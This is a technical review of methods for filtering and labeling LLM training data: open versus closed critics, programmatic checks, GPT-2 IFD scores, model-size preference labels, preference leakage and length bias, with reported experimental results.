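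The runs with open critics may also have used a different model to write the sixth response, since Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote it. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the critic, removing that response lowered the Llama student's win rate against GPT-4o by 6.9 points, more than the 5.2-point gap between the two critics in the table. If a weaker model wrote the sixth response in the open runs, that alone might explain the gap.

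### Keeping or dropping examples

Both experiments used critics to build preference pairs. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead swapped the critic in a filter that keeps or drops examples. They pooled 300,000 examples from five public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, and had three small models score them from 0 to 5: the closed GPT-4o mini and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each critic, they used its scores to select 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them.

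The table shows the student's average on five benchmarks with fixed answers. For comparison, random selection gave 57.4 and training on the full pool gave 57.7.

| How the scores were used | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only, as in AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| DEITA, which also considers complexity and variety | 59.7 | 59.7 | 56.6 |
| Pang and colleagues' method, original scores | 60.2 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
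| Pang and colleagues' method, corrected scores | 61.4 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

With the AlpaGasus method, the open critics did at least as well as the closed one. However, all three beat random selection by only about a point, so filtering brought little benefit that a worse critic could reduce. Pang and colleagues' own method ranks examples by score and then favours unusual ones. For all three critics, switching from the AlpaGasus method to this one made more difference than changing the critic.

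The one large loss in the table, with DEITA and the Llama critic, comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, the three DEITA students' averages are all between 62.0 and 62.1.

The same thing happened when Pang and colleagues kept only 1,000 examples. The student averaged 54.8 with GPT-4o mini's scores and 49.3 with Llama's, but without TruthfulQA the averages were 61.3 and 60.5. The student with the Llama critic scored 4.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 33.5 for the model before fine-tuning. The benchmark required exact matches, so the score may have dropped because the student stopped answering in the expected form. That would still be a fault, but it wouldn't show that Llama had let through more false statements.

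The choice of critic seems to matter less when the filter keeps more examples. With their method and uncorrected scores, the largest gap between students was 3.8 points at 5,000 examples and 1.4 points at 40,000. This makes sense because two critics' selections overlap more as each keeps a larger share of the pool.

Pang and colleagues' correction estimates how often a critic confuses one score with another:

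$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

where $y$ is the score an example deserves and $\tilde{y}$ is the score the critic gave. They don't know $y$, so they assume that examples with similar text deserve the same score. If an example scores 5 and its closest neighbours score 2, the 5 is probably a mistake. The estimates of $T$ tell them how many scores to change, and they change the ones that agree least with their neighbours.

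This correction raised the Llama critic's student from 59.2 to 60.2, level with GPT-4o mini's uncorrected result. But it could easily miss factual errors, because "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are nearly identical as text but should get opposite scores. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it matters less for them because their critics also score rarity and informativeness. The correction is unreliable for a developer who mainly wants to remove wrong answers.

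A test on medical data was too small to settle anything. In *MedSynth*, Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent patient cases and turn them into doctors' notes and conversations. A critic approved each case or sent it back with comments. The researchers made separate datasets with GPT-4o as the critic, with Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, and with no critic. They then trained students to turn conversations into notes, or notes into conversations, and a panel of three models compared the students' output.

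| Comparison | Writing notes | Writing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o critic against no critic | 57.5% to 42.5% | 45% to 55% |
| Llama critic against no critic | 47.5% to 52.5% | 55% to 45% |

The largest of these leads is 23 wins to 17 in 40 test cases. A fair coin would land heads at least 23 times in 40 tosses about a fifth of the time. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues suggest that the pipeline may be sensitive to the choice of model, but chance explains the results just as well.

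### Open filters in 2026

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses a much newer open critic. It trains agents to delegate parts of a task to other agents while giving them access only to the files and tools they need. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, wrote the tasks, carried them out, and then acted as critic, keeping 2,871 of the 4,413 recorded attempts.

Filtering helped. Before training, Qwen3.5-35B scored 30.8 on a test of managing other agents. It scored 44.6 after training on attempts the critic selected, and 32.8 after training on attempts selected at random.

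To check the critic, GLM-5.2, the experimenters had GPT-6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, judge 100 random attempts by the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91, so the true rate of agreement is plausibly between 84 and 95 percent. GLM-5.2 kept 65 percent of all the attempts. If GPT-6 Sol would keep a similar share, Cohen's kappa is about 0.80.

This is strong agreement, but it doesn't show how the choice of critic affects the student, because the experimenters trained no student on GPT-6 Sol's selection. If GLM-5.2 accepted all nine attempts on which the two critics disagreed, about 14 percent of its selection would be examples that GPT-6 Sol would drop. If GLM-5.2 rejected all nine, it only lost some usable data.

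A random sample of 100 also contains few examples of any rare error. GLM-5.2 found that an agent had opened a protected file in 129 of the 4,413 attempts, or about three in a sample of 100. The 91 percent figure therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the two models agree on this error, although the training is meant to prevent it.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used a far smaller critic on far more data. They turned real users' questions into about 18 million templates, such as a request to compare one thing with another. They matched these to web pages that could fill in the blanks and supply an answer, mostly in the page's own words. Flow Judge, an open-weight critic with 3.8 billion parameters, scored each pair from 1 to 5, and they kept those scoring at least 4.

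The finished dataset has over a billion pairs. Judging a billion pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $10 million at the 0.95 cents per verdict estimated earlier. At this scale, the practical alternative to a small open critic is often no critic. Patel and colleagues tested that alternative by training 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered pairs, using the same number of tokens for both.

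| Source of the web pages | MixEval, unfiltered | MixEval, filtered | Filtered model's win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, 300 billion tokens | 33.3 | 33.0 | 61.4% |
| IPT corpus, 23 billion tokens | 30.1 | 31.7 | 46.5% |

Filtering the larger collection clearly improved the student's chat responses, while filtering the smaller one made them slightly worse. Filtering had little effect on scores on MixEval, whose questions come mostly from academic benchmarks. Flow Judge was therefore useful in at least one case, but Patel and colleagues tried no stronger critic, so nobody knows how much more one would have helped.

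### Why a weaker critic can be enough

A critic with more accurate verdicts doesn't always produce a better student, as Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found in creative writing. Lambert and colleagues warn that a reward model's benchmark scores may not predict how well a student trained with it will do. For a filter that keeps or drops examples, we can use simple arithmetic to work out when a weaker critic is good enough.

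Suppose a teacher writes 100,000 examples, of which 60,000 are good. Critic A keeps 90 percent of the good examples and 10 percent of the bad ones. Critic B is worse, keeping 85 percent of the good and 20 percent of the bad. The share of good examples in the filtered data, or its purity, is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{g\,h}{g\,h + (1-g)\,f}$$

where $g$ is the share of good examples before filtering, $h$ is the share of good examples the critic keeps, and $f$ is the share of bad examples it keeps. For critic A, this is 54,000 out of 58,000, or 93.1 percent. For critic B, it is 51,000 out of 59,000, or 86.4 percent. Without a filter it would be 60 percent, so B provides about four fifths of A's improvement.

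The developer can also make B stricter. For the next table, we assume that B's scores for good and bad examples follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

| Filter | Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Total | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 54,000 | 4,000 | 58,000 | 93.1% |
| Critic B, original threshold | 51,000 | 8,000 | 59,000 | 86.4% |
| Critic B, stricter | 40,200 | 3,000 | 43,200 | 93.1% |
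| Critic B, very strict | 24,000 | 680 | 24,680 | 97.2% |

With the stricter threshold, B matches A's purity but keeps about 15,000 fewer examples. Using the weaker critic does no harm if the student performs as well without them. Otherwise, a cheap teacher can generate about 134,000 examples instead of 100,000, and B will then keep as many as A did.

Raising the threshold works only if the critic's scores are spread out. If nearly every example gets the top rating, the developer can't set the threshold any higher. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared two open-weight critics of similar size on samples of 30,000 examples from two instruction datasets. Qwen2-72B rated far more of the instructions "excellent" than Llama 3.3 70B and rarely gave the lower ratings.

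A stricter threshold is also inefficient against rare errors. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 examples are bad, perhaps because they contain dangerous medical advice. At its original threshold, B keeps 200 of them along with about 84,000 good examples. The stricter threshold cuts the 200 to 75, but it also discards almost 18,000 more good examples. Purity rises only from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, so it is a poor guide here. A separate check for dangerous medical advice would probably remove more bad examples and discard fewer good ones.

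No threshold helps with errors that B cannot detect. Suppose 5,000 of the original 40,000 bad examples contain a subtle calculation mistake, and B scores them exactly as it scores good examples. Any threshold then keeps the same share of these 5,000 as of the 60,000 good ones. Even if B removed every other bad example, purity could not exceed 60,000 out of 65,000, or 92.3 percent. To exceed that limit, the developer needs a critic that can follow the calculation or a program that checks the answer.

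## Can simpler signals do the critic's job?

A developer doesn't always need a model to read and grade every response. A program can check some answers, a very small model can estimate how much a model would learn from an example, and for preference pairs it may be enough to know which of two models is larger. All three methods work without a closed critic, but each replaces a different part of the critic's work.

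### Programs that check answers

Ettinger and colleagues used three kinds of checking program in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

- **Mathematics:** the program puts the student's answer and a reference answer into a standard form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 match, and compares them.
- **Programming:** the program runs the student's code on test cases.
- **Precise instructions:** a function checks each constraint, such as a word limit, and the response earns a reward only if it meets them all.

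For general chat they had no such program and used a model as the judge.

The same checks can filter data for SFT. For Olmo 3 Think, QwQ-32B answered instructions with precise constraints, and Ettinger and colleagues kept only the responses that met the constraints. Mathematics, programming and precise instructions make up about 83 percent of the SFT examples for the smaller Think model. For Olmo 3 Instruct, those subjects plus logic puzzles and similar reasoning tasks make up only about 56 percent. Even in these subjects, a program needs a reference answer or a set of tests to check a response, and a newly written problem has neither.

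Programs can also find instructions of the right difficulty. For the smaller Think model, Ettinger and colleagues had the student attempt each reinforcement learning problem eight times and dropped the problem if more than five attempts succeeded. For some chat instructions, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each and measured how many words these shared with a reference answer. They dropped instructions with very low overlap, which were probably faulty or too hard, and those with very high overlap.

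Checking responses doesn't always produce a better student. Tülu 3's developers made more than 66,000 preference pairs by adding constraints to existing instructions, and GPT-4o scored the responses as usual. When they checked the chosen responses with a program, only about 26,000 met their constraints, so GPT-4o had often given the top score to a response that broke an explicit rule. Perhaps none of the four responses obeyed the rule, or one that did scored lower on the other three qualities GPT-4o judged.

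Adding the 26,000 verified pairs to the existing data raised the student's score on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, by one point and slightly lowered its average across all benchmarks. One point is close to noise, since Ettinger and colleagues later found that IFEval scores vary by about 0.9 points between repeated runs. The check may have helped little because it discarded three fifths of the pairs, even though a chosen response that breaks a rule can still be better than the rejected one. Tülu 3's final dataset used the unverified pairs.

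Building an error into each preference pair worked better. GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in an instruction and answered the easier version. That answer became the rejected response to the original instruction. These pairs raised the IFEval score substantially but barely affected the average. A closed model still wrote the text, but no critic had to compare the responses.

### Scoring examples with GPT-2

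Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, filtered data with GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 can't follow a grading prompt, but it can calculate how likely a piece of text is. The filter uses its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a response $y$ of $N$ tokens after an instruction $x$:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big)$$

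A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it had eight equally likely choices. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score compares the perplexity with and without the instruction:

$$\text{IFD}(y\mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

Suppose a response has a perplexity of 20 on its own. If adding the instruction lowers this to 8, the score is 0.4, and the example is easy because the model can already use the instruction to predict the response. If the perplexity falls only to 18, the score is 0.9, and the student probably has more to learn. A score above 1 means the instruction made the response less likely, which suggests the two are mismatched. Li and colleagues therefore kept the examples with the highest scores below 1.

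GPT-2 predicts text much worse than a modern model, but the ratio removes much of this difference. A response full of rare words is hard for GPT-2 to predict with or without the instruction, so both perplexities rise and the ratio changes less. On Alpaca, GPT-2's IFD scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of Llama-2-7B, a model more than 50 times larger. On two datasets with better responses, the correlation was about 0.8. The agreement is weaker among the examples a filter would keep. Only 28 percent of the examples in GPT-2's top 5 percent of Alpaca were also in Llama-2-7B's top 5 percent, though chance would give 5 percent.

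The next table compares Llama-2-7B students trained on 5 percent of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, with one trained on all of it. GPT-4 judged their responses to 218 instructions.

| Selection method | Wins minus losses against the full-data student |
|---|---|
| IFD from Llama-2-7B | +66 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | +29 |
| IFD from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) | +21 |
| IFD from GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | +14 |
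| Random | −14 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | −161 |

GPT-2 selected data much better than chance and ran about 20 times as fast as Llama-2-7B. But Llama-2-7B's selection produced a clearly better student, perhaps because the student model itself gives the best measure of which examples are difficult for it. Llama-2-7B also has open weights, so a developer with a little more computing power can use it without depending on a closed model.

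GPT-2's selection helped less when the data were better. With a 13-billion-parameter student, it raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 35.0 to 45.7 percent, but only from 77.9 to 78.2 percent on a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. The comparison of filters includes no critic such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 can match one. Many selection methods also lost to random selection in the larger 2025 tests described earlier, which is another reason for caution.

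IFD scores are a poor guide to whether a response is true. If GPT-2 assigns "Sydney" and "Canberra" about the same probability as the capital of Australia, the two answers get similar scores, and a surprising wrong answer can score higher than an obvious right one. The score probably also favours long responses, because their later words can be predicted mostly from the earlier ones, so the instruction makes less difference. Since selecting the longest responses works well on Alpaca, length may explain part of GPT-2's success.

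### Using model size as the label

Geng and colleagues' delta learning method requires even less work per example. They took Tülu 3's 271,000 instructions and had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, without using a critic to evaluate the responses. They then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on the pairs with DPO.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
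|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, with GPT-4o as critic | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched Tülu 3's, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44 for Tülu 3's. Generating the responses took about 6 percent as much computing power.

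Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. It agreed with the size labels on 80.5 percent of them, and the student trained on its labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with the size labels. This comparison is the most direct evidence that model size can replace a closed critic, because only the labels changed and the responses stayed the same. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 55.0 with size labels and 54.8 with the original judged data.

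Delta learning removed closed models only from the preference stage. The student, the SFT version of Tülu 3, had already learned from responses by GPT-4o.

A formatting experiment shows why DPO can use responses that would be poor SFT examples. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged about 5.9 bold headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
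|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT pulled the model toward the examples, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO trained it to favor more headings, and it turned almost every word into one, far beyond anything in the data. A student can surpass both of the models it learns from in the same way, because DPO exaggerates the difference between them, but it will exaggerate a useless difference as readily as a useful one.

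### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues proved that this can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts examples into two classes. Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the vector of ideal weights. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. At 36 degrees, for instance, it mislabels 36/180, or 20 percent, of examples.

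Suppose the student is 80 percent accurate and its two teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate.

1. For each example, training makes the better teacher's label $y_c$ more likely and the weaker teacher's label $y_r$ less likely. If $p$ is the probability the student gives to label 1, its weights change in proportion to
$$(y_c - p)\,x - (y_r - p)\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$
The student's own prediction cancels out, and examples on which the teachers agree have no effect.
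2. Over many examples, the average change points in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, the better teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.
3. The part of $v$ that points toward $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of each teacher's angle with $\theta^*$. Here it is 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, even if both are poor.
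4. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes, which do the most harm if they resemble the student's own. Training helps at first if
$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$
where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's weights and of $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$. The product $\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$ measures how far the mistakes point the same way. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so this product is usually tiny. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition.
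5. Real training uses small random batches instead of the exact average. If the batches are large enough and the steps small enough, the student stays close to the average path and still improves.

The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If the three models' mistakes are unrelated, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2 percent accuracy. With endless training, its weights would align with $v$ and its accuracy would fall to about 57 percent. The six-point gain in the language model experiment must therefore depend on something the theorem's simple setup leaves out. The warning about training for too long does carry over, since scores on chat and logic puzzles in Olmo 3's tests with size labels stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

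### When size labels fail

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to see how different the two models in a pair need to be. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student improved as the gap between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also stopped mattering much once it matched the student's own.

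Training on two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. All three models were much stronger than the student, and training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour. A developer should therefore compare the two models in a pairing on a sample before training, though the 0.55 threshold may not hold for scores from another critic.

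Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. The original data raised the student's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average across the pairs they tried. The original data also improved all six of the other students they trained, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Data that preferred Qwen3 4B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's made half of those six worse and did little for the rest.

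Curci and colleagues blame habits of the two models that have nothing to do with quality. If the larger model uses some feature $f$, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller model in a share $p_r$, then someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its responses and the other in 30 percent, bullet points alone predict the label correctly 75 percent of the time. More data from the same two models won't help, because every pair has the same bias. In a varied pool of models, one that often uses bullet points is labeled better in some pairs and worse in others, so the bias partly cancels.

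Their data contain strong clues of this kind. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55 percent of the judged pairs. The OLMo 2 models wrote responses of similar length but formatted them differently. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given only features such as bold text and hash marks distinguished the responses of one pair of OLMo 2 models with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For another pair of models it scored 1. The heading experiment shows how such a difference can affect DPO training.

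Because the original data had both a judge and a varied pool, this comparison can't show which mattered. Curci and colleagues therefore tried a varied pool without a judge, using nine models and treating the one with better benchmark results as the winner. Three of four students did better than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The gains were still well below those from the judged data, so variety is probably only part of the explanation.

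It is unclear why size labels matched OLMo 2's judged data in one study and fell far behind in the other. Curci and colleagues used mostly smaller students and different pairs of models, and they didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. A developer can't assume a pair that worked for one student will work for another.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind OSReward, used several pairs in another way. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, they trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on each pair of models, then merged the adapters. Merging the adapters from three pairs raised Qwen3-8B's average on reasoning tests by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. Training on all the pairs at once did worse than using the best pair alone.

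Sun and colleagues also tested agents that search for information, where size labels alone were not enough. An agent's output must follow a strict format, so they checked the format of the chosen responses. In early trials, DPO still lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 percent. They restored that share by switching to a method that also trains the student to reproduce the chosen response.

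### Olmo 3's judge upgrade

Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 used both labels based on model size and a closed critic for Olmo 3 Instruct. They first updated the older pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the critic and using newer models to write the responses. A student trained on the resulting data did no better than one trained on the preference data from OLMo 2.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | BBH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
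|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New critic and newer response models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Size labels only (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
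| Size labels plus GPT-4.1's pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Ettinger and colleagues think the newer models all wrote such good responses that the chosen and rejected ones barely differed. They widened the gap by adding weak models and rejecting the worst response instead of a random lower-scoring one, which raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. The upgrade shows that a newer critic is of little use when the responses are too similar, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is no better a critic than GPT-4o, because the response models changed at the same time.

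Size labels alone did as well on average as the best GPT-judged pairs. They did much better on mathematics but worse on following precise instructions, where the student fell 4.6 points below its starting score.

Combining GPT-4.1's pairs with the size-based ones scored 2.8 points higher than using the size-based ones alone. More than two thirds of that gain came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without BBH, the gain was 1.0 point. The BBH increase is far larger than the normal variation between evaluations of one model, but another training run might not reproduce it.

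The result also doesn't show that the added pairs needed a closed critic. The responses GPT judged came from a variety of models, and that variety may have helped in the way Curci and colleagues describe. A fair test would have an open critic rank the same responses, but Ettinger and colleagues don't report such a test.

Dropping the critic also didn't remove the preference for longer responses. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. With size labels, a fifth of the pairs had a gap of at least 564 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues addressed this in both sets by removing chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, which requires only token counts.

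### Pairs for reasoning models

For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 labeled preference pairs only by model size, again preferring Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's. Few models' reasoning is public, so Ai2 couldn't assemble a varied pool of responses for a critic to rank.

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter Think model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before this stage | 70.3 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
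| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The same chosen responses made the student worse when it imitated them in SFT, but better when they were paired with rejected responses in DPO. The SFT result is surprising because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2, far above the student. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 32B's responses were weaker than those the student had already learned from. DPO did, however, lower the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

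In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such pairs need correct answers. They trained Nemotron-8B, an NVIDIA reasoning model, on mathematics pairs from two small models, without checking either answer. The model did about as well as when they trained it on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek R1, in which the chosen answer was verifiably right and the rejected one wrong.

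In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used one model to write all the responses and paired them in every combination of right and wrong. Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1 percent on mathematics. Choosing right answers over wrong ones raised this to 73.0, and choosing wrong answers over other wrong ones raised it to 71.9. Even choosing wrong answers over right ones raised it to between 71.9 and 73.0.

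Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But if reversed labels also help, some of the gain may not depend on which response is better. In the general-purpose tests by Geng and colleagues, reversing the labels lowered the student's average from 63.9 to 63.2, so wrong labels may not be harmless elsewhere.

A critic can still help choose among the pairs. Lee and colleagues had the open-weight gpt-oss-120b rate the reasoning in each response. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in quality worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable guide was how well each step followed from the one before.

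### What the critic still has to do

Model size can often replace the critic for preference pairs, provided that one model is clearly better and the developer tests the result on the intended student. It can't replace the threshold filter used for SFT, because a filter based on size would either keep all of a model's responses or drop them all. If Qwen 2.5 3B names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the response may do little harm in a preference pair where the other response is worse, but in SFT the student would learn to repeat the error.

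Size labels also work poorly for safety. When a user asks for something dangerous, the larger model may give a more capable and therefore more harmful answer, which the label would mark as better. A program can easily check formatting rules and word limits, but it can't easily check whether medical advice is safe.

About 950,000 of Olmo 3 Instruct's 2.15 million SFT examples fall outside the subjects where programs can readily check answers, so they would still need a critic. One verdict on each would cost roughly $600 at the DeepSeek rate calculated earlier. Since that is affordable, the main concern is whether an open critic can recognize the false and unsafe examples.

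## Which errors does a critic pass on to the student?

Even a critic that catches most false and unsafe examples has biases unrelated to quality. It may favour long answers or the style of a related model, and the student learns these biases from the examples the critic keeps. Switching from a closed critic to an open one removes some of them, leaves others unchanged, and can make one worse.

### Preference leakage between related models

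Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that grades a student is related to the model that wrote its training data. They define three relations:

- The same model does both jobs.
- One model inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
- Both belong to one family, such as GPT.

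In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 instructions. Li and colleagues used each set of answers to fine-tune one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. They chose the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' output. The three teachers then compared pairs of students on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

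The preference leakage score measures how far two judges each favour their own student:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini, as judges, each pick their own student in 60 percent of comparisons. Each student then wins 60 percent with one judge and 40 percent with the other, for an average of 50 percent, so the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent.

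| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row is hard to interpret because the score only compares the two judges with each other. GPT-4o and Llama may both have been unbiased, with only Gemini favouring its own student, or they may have shared a bias. In the second case, a developer who replaced GPT-4o with Llama would keep that bias.

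The bias shrank as the relation became more distant. The next table covers Mistral-7B students trained on data originally from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

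These figures are for judges related to the teacher. A critic seems to pass on much less of this bias than a teacher does. Li and colleagues tested the effect of verdicts alone by having GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of responses, then training students on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was only 5.2 percent. This fits the earlier Olmo 3 comparison, in which training on GPT-4.1's rankings gave no clear advantage when GPT-4.1 was the evaluator.

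Much of the bias comes from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier was right 82.4 percent of the time about which of three students had written an answer. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. They used Gemini 2.0 as the judge because Google had retired Gemini 1.5. Leakage was lowest on questions with one right answer, such as mathematics problems.

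Li and colleagues tested remedies on human-labelled pairs of responses, in which one response came from a student related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related student's response than wrongly rejected it. Without a remedy, the difference was 17.8 points. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from a separate set of examples and corrects for it, reduced the difference to 7.3 points, while asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses did not help, even though rewriting had reduced leakage in the other experiment.

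Open weights don't prevent any of this, because a developer could still use one model, such as Qwen3, to write the responses, filter them and grade the student. A fine-tuned critic can also be related to a closed model. Prometheus 2 learned from GPT-4's feedback, so it may favour students that learned from GPT-4's answers. Li and colleagues tested only the reverse case, in which the teacher had learned from the judge, so their figure of about 20 percent is a rough guide at best.

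Self-preference doesn't appear in every study. *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents, compared how accurately three open-weight models judged their own runs and other models' runs. It found no systematic self-preference, although the runs also differed in difficulty.

### A preference for longer answers

GPT judges and size labels both tend to favour longer answers, as in the Olmo 3 pairs. Judges often treat extra detail as a sign of quality, and larger models often write more. The next table combines figures from Curci and colleagues for several sets of preference pairs.

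| Preference pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 |

The size of the bias depends on the models. The Qwen3 pair, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3, has a strong length bias. For comparison, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses humans chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940.

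A judge's labels can also bias a student toward longer answers more than size labels do. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs of Qwen 2.5 responses, the student trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the student trained on size labels. Both students trained on the same pairs of responses, so the difference probably came from GPT-4o's choices.

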